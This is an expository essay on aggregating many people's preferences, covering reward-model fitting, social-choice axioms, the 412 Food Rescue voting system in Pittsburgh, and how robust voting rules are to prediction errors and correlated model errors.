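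Inconsistent answers can reduce the loss. Suppose each person instead follows a Bradley–Terry model with these utilities. The wealthier users, who barely care, pick the answer without the information only 52.5% of the time, while the others almost always pick the one with it. Overall, 58% of judgements favour including the information, so the pooled model includes it. But this works only if inconsistency reflects weak feeling. If the wealthier users cared just as little but answered 95% consistently, only 24% of judgements would favour including it. So any guarantee that relies on this effect must assume something about how inconsistency relates to strength of feeling.

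Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled model ranks alternatives by average utility when the differences between people act like independent noise with the same distribution for every alternative. Opinions about the Pell Grant vary far more than opinions about most advice, which violates that assumption. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Changing the training formula would not remove this limit, but asking people how much each answer matters to them could help if their replies were comparable.

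A high average isn't always the right goal either. The Borda score gives each person's favourite full marks and their least favourite none, however strongly they prefer one to the other, so a few people with extreme preferences cannot dominate. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Rejecting what everyone prefers

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a pooled model that calculates scores from features can rank an alternative above one that everybody prefers to it, which a Borda count never does. This violates Pareto optimality, Arrow's condition that the collective ranking must respect unanimous preferences. The paper also studies pairwise majority consistency, which means that the model must choose a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair if it can produce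 one.

The following example adapts their proof. Six chatbot answers have two features each. Sixty percent of contributors give the features weights of 1 and 3, and the other 40% give them weights of −1 and 0. Everyone judges every pair of answers without error.

| Answer | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| *a′* | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
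| *b* | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| *b′* | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| *c* | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c′* | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Both groups prefer *c′* to *c*, but the pooled Bradley–Terry model, with weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, ranks *c* higher. The majority prefers *c′* because it has more of the second feature, and the minority prefers it because it has less of the first. The other 14 pairs pull the pooled weights towards a compromise that reflects neither reason, and *c* and *c′* are so similar that comparing them has little effect on the weights. The model could also produce the majority's ranking, with weights of 1 and 3, so it fails both requirements.

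Ge and colleagues prove that many other fitting formulas can fail in the same ways. Counting only the majority's preference in each pair restores majority consistency, but no method that uses only those majority preferences can guarantee Pareto optimality with linear scores. They therefore propose a Copeland-based rule limited to rankings that a linear function can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these rankings, the rule puts the answer with the highest possible Copeland score first, then fills second place the same way, and so on. It satisfies both majority consistency and Pareto optimality, and it runs in reasonable time.

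*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead writes the requirements as constraints in an optimisation problem. Any solution to one version satisfies Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency. A second version also guarantees that a majority winner comes first when there is one. It handles majority cycles by discarding some majority preferences, but never unanimous ones.

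These proofs show that failures are possible but not how often they happen. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they were not trying to outperform existing training methods. Their model also keeps the features fixed, which is like training only the last layer of a neural network. A network that can change its features might learn to separate *c* from *c′*. A developer using the new rule would have to estimate which preferences are unanimous, because real contributors judge only a small sample of pairs. One careless answer could make a unanimous preference look divided.

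### Keeping the disagreement in the model

Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising the voters with a small number of models, as a compromise between one model and a million. The swap-dominance theorem would no longer apply, so the designers would again have to choose a voting rule.

The pooled scores always give top priority to the healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks, although some workers made other choices. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, instead keeps a range of preference functions. Her method estimates how weights vary across the population. Each time a patient and donor join the exchange, it draws a new set of weights at random and uses them to score the possible recipients of the donor's kidney. In simulations, the average recipient ranked 3.24 out of eight, where 1 is best, compared with 3.66 for the pooled scores and 4.06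 with no priorities. But Freedman calculated these ranks with the same random preference functions that had guided the matches, which gives her method an advantage. The test does not show that the workers would have preferred her method's decisions. The method gives less common views some influence, but also makes a patient's priority depend partly on chance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give each chatbot answer a range of scores. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every answer, and the chance that a person prefers *a* to *b* is

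Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

A wide range suggests that people disagree about the answer or judged it by different standards. The researchers tested this on data in which half the judgements concerned helpfulness and half harmlessness, without telling the models which was which. They then tried jailbreaks, prompts designed to get harmful answers. An ordinary pooled model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts. The best alternative cut this to 13.4% by ranking answers by the very low end of their ranges, so that an answer had to do well by both standards. Its accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Without this cautious ranking, the new models did worse than the ordinary one, at 30.5% and 32.1%, so the improvement came from the ranking method. The ranges can reveal a disagreement, but they don't identify who holds which view.

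Keeping separate models for different users or groups would show this if the data were good enough, but the 2026 experiments with personalised reward models found little or no benefit. Where separate models work, a chatbot could give different users different answers, so many questions would need no collective ranking. But a donated kidney or a van of food can go to only one place at a time, so allocating it would still require a rule for combining the models.

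## A complete system: allocating donated food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue wanted such a rule because its dispatchers had too many donations to place and because about 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Lee and colleagues report that nobody had planned this imbalance. Dispatchers often chose whatever was convenient, and they tended to think of organisations they had used recently.

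The staff wanted to spread donations more fairly but were unsure how much extra driving that was worth. The researchers defined equity as giving food to recipients with greater need, and efficiency as a short distance between donor and recipient. Over a year, they asked people connected with the charity how to balance the two.

### The participants

All three employees who oversaw donation matching took part. By emailing its contacts, the charity also recruited eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers. The study produced 23 models, counting as one volunteer a couple who answered together and shared a model.

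The individual sessions took at least four hours per person in total, plus questions to answer at home, and the researchers paid participants $10 an hour. Fifteen participants completed every session. The other eight left after one or two because their schedules or jobs changed. Four of the six donors left, compared with three of the eight recipient representatives and one volunteer. The final system kept the models of all eight who left, although these participants never saw how their models behaved or had the chance to replace them.

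### The eight features

The researchers took the features from earlier interviews about what makes an allocation fair, keeping those that people had mentioned most often and that had reliable data.

| Feature | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | Expected drive from donor to recipient | 0 to over 60 minutes |
| Recipient size | Clients served each month | 0 to 1,000 |
| Food access | How easily people in the clients' neighbourhood can get fresh, healthy food | Normal, low or extremely low |
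| Income level | Median household income in that neighbourhood | $0 to over $100,000 |
| Poverty rate | Share of people there below the federal poverty line | 0 to 60% |
| Last donation | Time since the organisation last received food | 1 to 12 weeks, or never |
| Total donations | Donations received in the past three months | 0 to 12 |
| Donation type | Common (bread or produce) or uncommon (such as meat or dairy) | Two types |

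The list leaves out each organisation's address and type, such as shelter or pantry. Lee and colleagues worried that these details would suggest the clients' race, gender or age and invite prejudiced answers. Leaving them out also prevented contributors from prioritising shelters for reasons other than prejudice.

Donation type is the same for both organisations in a pair, so for each contributor who took it into account, the researchers fitted one model for common donations and another for uncommon ones. Each model was trained on only about half of the person's answers, but predictions still improved overall.

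### Two ways to build a model

Participants explained their thinking aloud as they judged the 40 to 50 pairs in the first session. The researchers fitted a linear Thurstone–Mosteller model to each person's answers.

The researchers also tried more flexible models. Several people preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a straight line cannot represent. Adding a squared term for each feature captured these preferences better but made predictions slightly less accurate, probably because the model had to estimate more weights from the same few answers. More complicated curves did even worse, and decision trees overfitted the training answers.

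In the second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. They gave points to the values of each feature, such as more points for a higher poverty rate, and the organisation with the most points would get the food. They tried their rules on three to five pairs and adjusted them. Participants could then go back to the comparisons with a clearer idea of what they wanted. Thirteen answered another 50 to 100 questions, and the researchers used the new answers to retrain those participants' models.

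Before the third session, all participants answered the same 50 new comparisons. A researcher then showed each participant graphs of their two models, labelled only "Model X" and "Model Y", and went through every pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Before learning which model was which, participants chose the one that better represented their thinking.

### How well the models predicted

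The learned models predicted about 83% of the fresh answers on average, compared with 78% for the explicit rules. These averages cover 14 people, because one employee did not answer the test questions. Kahng and colleagues give a higher figure for the same project, about 90%. For the eight people who left early, the learned models predicted an average of 82% of the answers held out from their original sets.

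The five-point difference is weak evidence that learning works better than writing rules. The learned model did better for ten people, the explicit rule did better for three, and the two tied for one. The sample is small, and Lee and colleagues make no general claim. The test also favoured the learned models because it used the same kind of question they were trained on. Many participants had updated their learned model after writing their rule, so the model was closer to their current views.

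The learned models' accuracy also varied widely between people, from 56% to 94%. The lowest figure, hardly better than guessing, was for a volunteer whose explicit rule predicted 80% of the same answers. Those answers were therefore fairly predictable, and the problem lay in the learned model or the judgements used to train it. Explicit rules were more accurate than learned models for three of the five volunteers tested, and for nobody in the other groups.

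People are not perfectly consistent, so no model could be expected to predict every answer. Lee and colleagues noticed informally that the learned models were less accurate for participants who said they applied their rules inconsistently.

### Which model represents the person

Ten of the 15 people who completed the sessions chose the learned model. Many had built it last, and some thought it balanced the features with more nuance. Four of the five who chose their explicit rule said it handled the features better. A learned model might, for example, keep adding points for larger organisations even when the person did not want it to.

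The fifth was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His learned model predicted 90% of his answers, while his rule predicted 76%. He still chose the rule, because he did not trust his own answers to the comparisons. He thought that a policy should come from principles and that people should then accept the results. Higher accuracy could not change his mind, since it only showed that the model matched judgements he considered less reliable than his rule.

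One of the charity's employees had two models with different priorities. The comparisons reminded her of her daily work, and the model fitted to them gave a lot of weight to travel time. When she wrote a rule, she thought about ideal allocations and gave priority to income and poverty. She chose the model fitted to her comparisons because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

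Her choice is reasonable if the comparisons reminded her of real constraints she had overlooked when writing the rule. But the charity wanted the system partly because its everyday decisions favoured convenience, and a model trained on judgements made with daily operations in mind could preserve some of that habit. Many participants found the comparisons emotional because they thought of real organisations, while one volunteer called writing rules "robotic".

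### What the models had in common

All groups preferred recipients in poorer areas with less access to food, and distance was among the top three features for each group. They disagreed mainly about how to balance these considerations. The staff gave travel time and the last donation much more weight than anything else. Donors, volunteers and recipient representatives weighted most features about equally. Organisation size mattered less to them, and opinions on it were divided.

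Staff also corrected some of their assumptions by comparing models. They had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but only some did, while others gave equal weight to the recipients' needs. One employee wondered whether the charity had been hearing mainly from volunteers who complained. The employees also discovered that some of them favoured medium-sized organisations and others large ones. A charity could learn this from individual models even if it never used them to vote.

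### Giving the groups different weights

An ordinary Borda count would have given each of the 23 models the same influence. Lee and colleagues asked participants whether that was right, and all but one said that a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they proposed giving 46% of the votes to the staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Thirteen of the 15 people asked gave the staff the most votes because the staff ran the service and knew the whole operation. Nearly everyone, including the donors, put donors last or joint last because donors have no part in the process once the food leaves their premises.

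The system gives each group a fixed number of votes out of 100 and divides them equally among its members. Each employee's ranking therefore counts as 46/3 votes.

| Group | Models | Group's votes | Votes per model | Group's votes if all models counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 | 13 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 | 35 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 | 26 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 | 26 |

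One employee therefore counts about five times as much as one recipient representative and more than eight times as much as one donor. If an employee ranks a pantry ten places above a shelter, the pantry gains a lead of 153 Borda points. If five recipient representatives each rank the shelter ten places above the pantry, they reduce that lead by only 150 points.

The weights also make an individual's choice of model more important. When the employee with two conflicting models chose the one that favoured short drives, she decided how roughly 15 of the 100 votes would be cast.

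Fixing each group's total prevents a group from gaining influence by recruiting more people, but it also makes each person's influence depend on how many people in their group took part. Recipient organisations have more votes in total than volunteers, but each recipient representative has slightly less influence than each volunteer because eight people share the recipients' votes, while six share the volunteers'. If only the five recipient representatives who completed the study had counted, each would have had 4.8 votes.

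Participants generally accepted the Borda count. The researchers avoided the words "democratic" and "equal" when describing it, but four people praised it as democratic, and five liked that it gave every organisation a score. Three had difficulty thinking of an alternative, so their approval is a weak reason to prefer Borda to Copeland or another rule. Lee and colleagues also chose Borda for a theoretical reason concerning errors in the learned rankings.

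### The test on past donations

Lee and colleagues ran the system on the 1,760 donations the charity handled between March and August 2018. For each donation, they first removed organisations that did not take that type of food or would not be open for at least two hours before 6 p.m. They then compared the system's allocations with the dispatchers' decisions.

| | Voting system | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
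| Gini index of donations per organisation | 42 | 68 |
| Median donations per organisation | 4 | 2 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 20 | 59 |
| Share going to the half that received least | About 20% | About 5% |
| Median distance | 5.5 miles | 6.15 miles |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 21.6% | 18.3% |
| Median household income in the recipient's area | $40,275 | $42,255 |

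The Gini index measures inequality, from 0 when every organisation gets the same number of donations to 100 when one gets them all. The fall from 68 to 42 is large. In the dispatchers' records, 103 of the 380 organisations received nothing in five months, while an even split would have given each organisation four or five donations.

The system also gave more to areas with poor access to food. The differences in poverty and income are smaller than the change in the Gini index, but they are in the direction the contributors wanted. The dispatchers had neither favoured nor neglected poor areas, since their decisions had closely followed the overall mix of recipients.

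The system improved equity and shortened drives at the same time, although the charity had worried about trading one for the other. Both can improve when the existing allocations are inefficient. For example, a dispatcher who repeatedly calls a familiar organisation some distance away may be passing over a closer one that has received nothing for weeks. Sending a donation to the closer organisation instead can shorten the drive and make the distribution fairer.

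### What could explain the improvement

The test does not show that the contributors' preferences caused the improvement. Two of the eight features record how recently and how often an organisation has received food, and any rule that favours organisations with few recent donations will tend to spread food more evenly, whoever chose the weights. Lee and colleagues also tested choosing at random among the available organisations, which distributed food even more equally, with a Gini index of 32. The voting system's advantage over random choice is that it also takes need and distance into account.

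A designer could have done that without asking anybody, for example by adding up points for a short drive, a long wait since the last donation and a high poverty rate. Lee and colleagues did not compare their system with such a rule, a pooled model or an unweighted Borda count. Running all of these on the same 1,760 donations would show how much the individual models and the votes contribute. If a simple rule matched the results in the table, the remaining reason to use the voting system would be the value of giving people a say.

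The comparison with the dispatchers may also be too favourable to the voting system. The simulation assumed that every organisation that was open and took the right type of food would accept a donation, and that a volunteer would deliver it. Dispatchers had to find an organisation that answered the phone and said yes. Raman, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *RescueLens*, found that volunteers' comments on 412 Food Rescue deliveries included reports of a closed pantry and of recipients whom nobody could reach. Such obstacles may explain some of the inequality in the dispatchers' records, and the voting system would face them too.

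The simulation also left out the dispatcher, who in practice would choose from the twelve organisations at the top of the list. A dispatcher in a hurry might keep choosing familiar organisations, and the distribution would then improve less than it did in the simulation.

The Gini index gives each organisation equal weight, even though they serve different numbers of people. One participant's after-school programme served 20 clients a month and another's food pantry served 500. If both received the same number of similar donations, each child in the programme would get 25 times as much food as each client of the pantry. A more even distribution among organisations is therefore not necessarily fairer to the people who eat the food, and Lee and colleagues do not report how much food each client would receive.

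In the interviews, all the participants said that being included made the algorithm and the charity seem fairer. Eight became more sympathetic to the charity, some because they had seen how hard the decisions were. However, there was no comparison group, and the people who stayed for a year may have been the most enthusiastic. The study also cannot show whether organisations that took no part would trust the system.

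### After 2019

Lee and colleagues built the system's screen into the software 412 Food Rescue already used, and planned a field deployment with more participants, including the people who receive the food. Nobody appears to have published results from it. When Procaccia taught the case in spring 2026, all his empirical results still came from the 2019 paper. Lee's laboratory lists the project in UT Austin's *Current Projects* and is looking for ways to use the framework more widely while respecting each community's interests.

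Dispatchers at 412 Food Rescue now use a ranked list, but it appears to work differently. Food Rescue Hero is a software platform used by food rescue organisations in many places. Its *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee and a colleague. The tool removes organisations that are closed or cannot take the food, then moves the others up the list if they are near the donor or have not received food for a while. The description does not mention individual models or voting.

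Distance and the time since the last donation are similar to the two features that the charity's staff weighted most heavily in the study. The tool does not yet use data on food insecurity, which Food Rescue Hero says is unavailable in some of the areas it serves. If this description is complete, the tool leaves out the measures of need that the other groups weighted about as heavily as distance. It may still be a sensible compromise, since it works in every area and is easy for dispatchers to understand.

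In a review of its 2024 updates, Food Rescue Hero reports that more food went to organisations that had previously received few donations, but it gives no figures. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue says the tool has made it easier to reach newer and underserved organisations and to train new staff. These reports are encouraging for ranked lists in general, but they are not evidence that voting produces a better list.

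Other research with the charity has focused on volunteers. *A Deployment Study of a Data-Driven Volunteer Engagement System for Food Security* addresses the uncertainty of relying on them to collect and deliver the food. Raman and colleagues built a system, in use since May 2025, that sorts volunteers' comments and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact. An organiser told them that the charity now deals with about 800 recipients. The 2019 preference functions could rank that many, but they would still reflect what 23 participants thought several years ago.

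Food Drop, a programme in Indiana that sends rejected truckloads of food to food banks, has an automated system that chooses the food bank by a rule its designers wrote. Alexandros Psomas, who also worked on the Pittsburgh study, helped to build it. *Automating Food Drop* (Mertzanidis, Psomas and Verma, 2024) explains that the system considers only the food bank nearest the driver's starting point and the one nearest the destination. It picks whichever has so far received less food per food-insecure person it serves. If that food bank refuses, the system tries another, and after five refusals a person takes over.

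The rule never makes a driver travel more than three times the length of the shortest route that passes through a food bank. At worst, the driver goes to the food bank nearest the start, comes back and then drives to the destination. This round trip is at most twice as long as the shortest route, and the remaining drive is at most as long as that route. The same reasoning applies to the food bank nearest the destination. Mertzanidis and colleagues prove that no rule with a stricter limit on driving can guarantee meaningful fairness.

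In simulations for Indiana, the amount of food per person became nearly equal across food banks, and drivers travelled only 12% further on average than on their best route. These results cannot be compared directly with those from Pittsburgh. The designers could prove limits on driving and unfairness in advance, which the Pittsburgh system does not offer, but the fairness guarantee depends on trucks starting and finishing roughly where food-insecure people live. The designers also decided that fairness meant an equal amount of food per person, while in Pittsburgh the contributors decided how much weight to give need relative to distance.

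## How errors in the learned preferences affect the ranking

The learned models in Pittsburgh mispredicted about one in six of the contributors' new answers. Such errors are more likely to change the collective ranking when contributors are closely divided. If 20 of 23 contributors prefer the pantry to the shelter, the models can misjudge eight of those 20 and the pantry still wins the head-to-head vote. If only 12 prefer it, one error among those 12 is enough to reverse the result.

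A voting rule is robust to prediction error if it is likely to give the same ranking from the predicted preferences as from the true ones. Kahng and colleagues proposed robustness as a guide to choosing a rule for virtual democracy. Robustness differs from accuracy, which is the share of individual comparisons that the models predict correctly. A robust rule is not necessarily a good one, since ranking the organisations alphabetically would be perfectly robust because it ignores preferences.

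### A model of prediction errors

Kahng and colleagues describe the errors with the Mallows model, which dates from 1957. In this model, a predicted ranking becomes less likely with every pair that it puts in the wrong order. If it disagrees with the contributor's true ranking on *d* pairs, its probability is

φᵈ / Z

where φ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of noise, and Z is the sum of φᵈ over all possible rankings, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a contributor's true ranking is pantry, shelter, programme, and φ is 0.5. The prediction is then exactly right 38% of the time. Each of the two rankings with one pair reversed has a 19% chance, and the complete reversal has a 5% chance.

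Statisticians usually apply the model to a group with one true ranking that people perceive imperfectly. Here each contributor has their own true ranking, and the noise comes from the fitted model.

The designers can measure accuracy but not φ, and the relationship between the two depends on which pairs are in the test. Under the Mallows model, two neighbours in the true ranking come out in the right order with probability 1/(1 + φ). If the roughly 90% accuracy that Kahng and colleagues report applied to neighbours, φ would be 0.11, and organisations 30 places apart would almost never change order. This estimate is too optimistic because most test questions compare organisations that are further apart. The researchers therefore assume that the accuracy applies to the organisations in places 1 and κ of the true ranking. With κ at 30, φ is about 0.9, and neighbours come out in the right order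 only 53% of the time. Nobody knows the best value of κ, so the theorem allows for any value.

### Why the Borda count is robust

Suppose *n* contributors have equal votes, and one alternative's average Borda score under the true rankings is at least 2*s* points higher than another's. The theorem guarantees that the Borda count on the predicted rankings keeps the two in the right order with probability at least

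1 − εⁿ, provided that *s* ≥ T κ log κ

Here ε can be any positive number, however small, and T is a constant that depends only on ε and the measured accuracy, which must be above one half. The required lead grows only slightly faster than κ. If the lead is large enough, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially as the number of contributors grows.

The proof starts with a single predicted ranking, in which the chance that an organisation moves at least *s* places in a given direction is at most φˢ/(1 − φ). With φ at 0.9, this is about 5% for 50 places and 0.03% for 100. For an organisation's average score to fall by *s*, the errors must add up to *ns* places across all *n* contributors, and each extra place multiplies the bound by φ. For large *s*, the number of ways to divide those places among the contributors grows too slowly to offset the falling probabilities. Two organisations 2*s*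 points apart can change order only if the higher one loses at least *s* points or the lower one gains at least *s*, and both become very unlikely as *s* grows.

The guarantee is weak for a small charity. If φ is 0.9 and 23 contributors have equal votes, the bound in the proof ensures an error rate below 5% only when two organisations are on average about 164 places apart in a list of 380. The true error rate may be far lower, but the theorem provides no useful guarantee for organisations competing closely for a place on the dispatcher's list of twelve. Unequal votes weaken the averaging further, so that with the Pittsburgh weights, 23 models average out independent errors only about as well as 12 models with equal votes.

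Kahng and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 voters and 40 alternatives. They generated true rankings, added Mallows noise to each one, and counted how often the Borda count reversed a pair. When all the voters' rankings came from the same Mallows model, there were no reversals for φ up to 0.3. At 0.4, the average error rate stayed below 1% even for alternatives with similar scores. At 0.9, it could approach one half for near-ties, but it fell quickly as the gap in average scores grew. The pattern was similar when some or half of the voters came from a group with the opposite ranking. The same φ controlled both how much the voters disagreed and how noisy the predictions were, so the results do not separate the two effects. The simulations tested only the Borda count.

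### Why majority rules can fail

The second theorem concerns rules, such as Copeland's and Kemeny's, that follow the head-to-head majorities whenever these form a consistent order. For any level of noise, Kahng and colleagues construct a profile with large majorities on every pair. If there are enough voters, the predicted rankings will almost certainly produce a different order from the true rankings.

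In the construction, 100 contributors rank 40 organisations, and φ is 0.5. Of these contributors, 55 rank the pantry first and the shelter second. The other 45 rank the shelter first and the pantry last, with the remaining organisations in the same order as in the first group. The pantry therefore beats the shelter by 55 to 45 on the contributors' true preferences. In the first group the two organisations are neighbours, so the models reverse them a third of the time. In the second group they are 39 places apart, so the models almost never reverse them. On average, about 37 predicted votes go to the pantry and 63 to the shelter. With more contributors in the same proportions, the wrong result becomes more certain, and Copeland's rule places the pantry fifth. The predicted majorities still form a consistent order, so the designer can't tell from them that anything is wrong.

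The Borda count hardly changes in this example. The pantry's average score goes from 21.45 to 21.35, because the models can only move it down in the first group's rankings and only up in the second's. But the pantry was already tied for 18th under Borda with the true rankings, so a designer who believes that the majority winner should get the food would not be much reassured by that stability. Kahng and colleagues note that the two theorems are not directly comparable, because they measure leads in different ways.

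Copeland's rule tended to produce the most robust winners in simulated elections, so the theorem should not be taken to mean that the rule is usually fragile. Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners*, added Mallows noise to simulated elections with 100 voters and ten candidates, and measured how much noise it took to bring the original winner's chance of winning below half. Borda tended to rank second for robustness and plurality last. Copeland winners became more fragile when the electorate split into two camps with opposite rankings. If everyone within a camp votes alike, the top two candidates are neighbours in every voter's ranking, and swapping them in a few votes can reverse their order in the collective ranking.

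*Smoothed Analysis of Social Choice, Revisited* (Flanigan, Halpern and Psomas, 2022) adds independent noise to each ranking in an arbitrary profile. It finds that a rule such as Borda still sometimes fails to choose the majority winner, but that a small group of voters is unlikely to be able to change the winner. The total number of voters needed for this second result grows moderately with the number of alternatives for plurality and Borda, and exponentially for some other rules.

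Robustness is therefore a good reason to prefer Borda to plurality, but a weaker one to prefer it to Copeland. A charity could compare the rules by adding noise to its own predicted rankings and seeing which results change.

### Errors that the models share

Both theorems assume that the errors in different people's models are independent. In practice, the models use the same list of features and the same mathematical form, so they can all be wrong in the same direction. If the list leaves out whether an organisation has a refrigerator, every model will overrate organisations that cannot store fresh food. If several contributors prefer medium-sized organisations, as some did in Pittsburgh, those contributors' linear models will all score the largest or smallest ones incorrectly.

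A held-out test may not detect that the features leave out something the person cares about, such as whether an organisation has a refrigerator. The test questions describe organisations by the same features as the training questions, so a model can predict every answer correctly and still rank real organisations in an order the person would reject.

An invented example shows how much it matters whether the models' errors are independent. Contributors actually rank the shelter ten places above the pantry on average, but each model's estimate of that gap has a random error with a standard deviation of 30 places. The table gives the chance that the Borda count puts the two in the wrong order.

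| Errors in the models | 23 contributors | 100 contributors | 1,000 contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5.5% | 0.04% | Almost 0 |
| Correlation of 0.2 between any two models | 25% | 23% | 23% |
| Independent, plus a shared error of 15 places in the pantry's favour | 79% | 95% | Almost 100% |

Recruiting more people averages out independent errors, but it barely helps when errors are correlated, and it makes the wrong answer more certain when all the models share a bias. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the loss. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, *n* votes reduce error as much as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 23 votes are equivalent to about four independent votes, and no number of votes is equivalent to more than five.

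Digital twins are especially prone to this problem if they all run on the same language model. Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, used two language models to predict how survey respondents had voted in the US presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020. About 85% of the individual predictions were right, yet the predicted vote share of a demographic group could be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 voted Democratic and the model makes 15 mistakes. If eight mistakes favour one party and seven favour the other, the predicted Democratic total is off by only one vote. If all 15 are Republican voters predicted to have voted Democratic, the group's predicted Democratic share is 75% instead of 60%.

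Asking the language model several times and taking its most common answer did not reduce these errors, because the model repeated the same mistakes. Instructing it to be fair could double the error for a group. Changing the information it received about each voter had more effect. Leaving out education reduced the largest error for any education group by 64% with one of the models, without lowering accuracy. But leaving out race raised the average error across groups by more than 40%. A designer therefore has to test each change rather than assume that a shorter profile will be fairer.

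An earlier study by Majumdar and others found that language models' choices matched human choices more consistently for the group than for individuals. Qi and colleagues consider the two findings compatible, since aggregation can cancel out random mistakes but not systematic ones. Gudiño-Rosero notes that people also differ in how much text and other data they produce, which makes it harder still for digital twins to represent them fairly.

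Using several language models may not make the errors independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested whether better ways of combining language models' judgements could compensate. On one set of questions, a majority vote was right 72% of the time, 22 percentage points below the level expected from independent judges. Weighting the judges by accuracy added only 0.2 points. Across four sets of questions, the best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap.

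*CARE* (2026) instead tries to estimate the shared causes of error, such as a liking for long answers. For a food charity, it would be simpler to ask contributors what information was missing and add it to the questions.

### Measuring the collective result

Online platforms that infer participants' missing votes face the same problem. Lequeu and colleagues measured it in 14 consultations from Polis, Remesh and Make.org. The four from Make.org alone had about 90,000 participants and 1.2 million votes. Participants agreed or disagreed with proposals instead of comparing them in pairs. The researchers hid some of the votes and predicted them with methods that ranged from matching people with similar voting records to neural networks and a prompted language model.

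They measured accuracy as the average of the success rates for votes in favour and votes against, so that a method could not do well just by predicting the more common answer. They then compared the completed votes with the original pattern of opinion in three ways.

| Measure | What it shows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approval-rate hit ratio | Share of proposals whose approval rate, with inferred votes included, is within the 95% confidence interval from the observed votes | No method exceeded 95% on any consultation |
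| Consensus distortion | Largest error in any group's approval rate for a proposal, averaged over proposals | 21.7 percentage points for the best method |
| Community stability | Whether people who voted alike still cluster together, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is what chance would give | 22.9 for the best method |

Accurate methods did not reliably preserve the collective pattern. Differences in accuracy accounted for only 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 14% in community stability and 13% in consensus distortion between political groups. The most accurate method, a neural network that treats votes as links between people and proposals, came fifth on hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Using more votes from each participant improved accuracy and reduced consensus distortion, but had little effect on the hit ratio or community stability.

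These measures have limits. The confidence interval assumes that the people who voted on a proposal resemble those who did not, so a method that correctly adjusts for a skewed group of voters could get a lower hit ratio. Consensus distortion uses the largest error for any group, which a few unusual votes in a small group can inflate. Even so, the results are a strong reason to check the collective ranking as well as the individual predictions.

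The Pittsburgh project had suitable data for such a check, because nearly all the participants who stayed to the end answered the same 50 new comparisons. For each pair, a researcher could count how many people chose each organisation and compare the result with the models' predicted vote. The number of pairs where the predicted majority differed from the actual one would show how far individual errors had cancelled out. Testing the Borda count this way would require the participants to rank a short list of organisations themselves.

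### When a few judgements decide first place

A ranking can also depend on a handful of judgements out of many thousands. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two language models' answers to the same prompt, and it ranks the language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the results. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of judgements whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so their method estimates how much each judgement contributes to the gap between two language models' scores. It then removes the most influential judgements and refits the Bradley–Terry model to confirm that the order changes. This check ensures that the changes it reports are real, though the method can miss some fragile rankings.

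| Ranking | Judgements or matches | Removals that change first place | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| Search Arena, human judges | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Two votes decided first place on Chatbot Arena. In both, the second-place language model lost to a much lower-ranked opponent, one ranked 43rd and the other 45th. Such defeats have a large effect because the fitted model gave them a low probability. The MT-bench ranking was much more stable, possibly because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions.

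These are worst cases. When Huang and colleagues removed 1% of the human judgements from Chatbot Arena at random, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. On every other ranking, the leader stayed first in every trial. The top two models on Chatbot Arena were nearly tied, which suggests that the data could not show which was better.

A single answer can matter much more in a model of one person. The contributor who chose the nearer of two organisations in eight of ten comparisons had a weight of −0.084 per minute. Removing one of the two answers that favoured the farther organisation changes the weight to −0.122, which is almost 50% larger in magnitude. If that contributor were one of the three Pittsburgh employees, the change would affect about 15 of the 100 votes.

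### Reporting the uncertainty

Designers can estimate how much the ranking depends on the particular answers they happened to collect. The standard technique is the bootstrap, which works like this for a single donation:

1. For each contributor, draw judgements at random from the ones they gave, until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
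2. Refit every preference function to the new sets.
3. Rank the organisations and apply the voting rule again.
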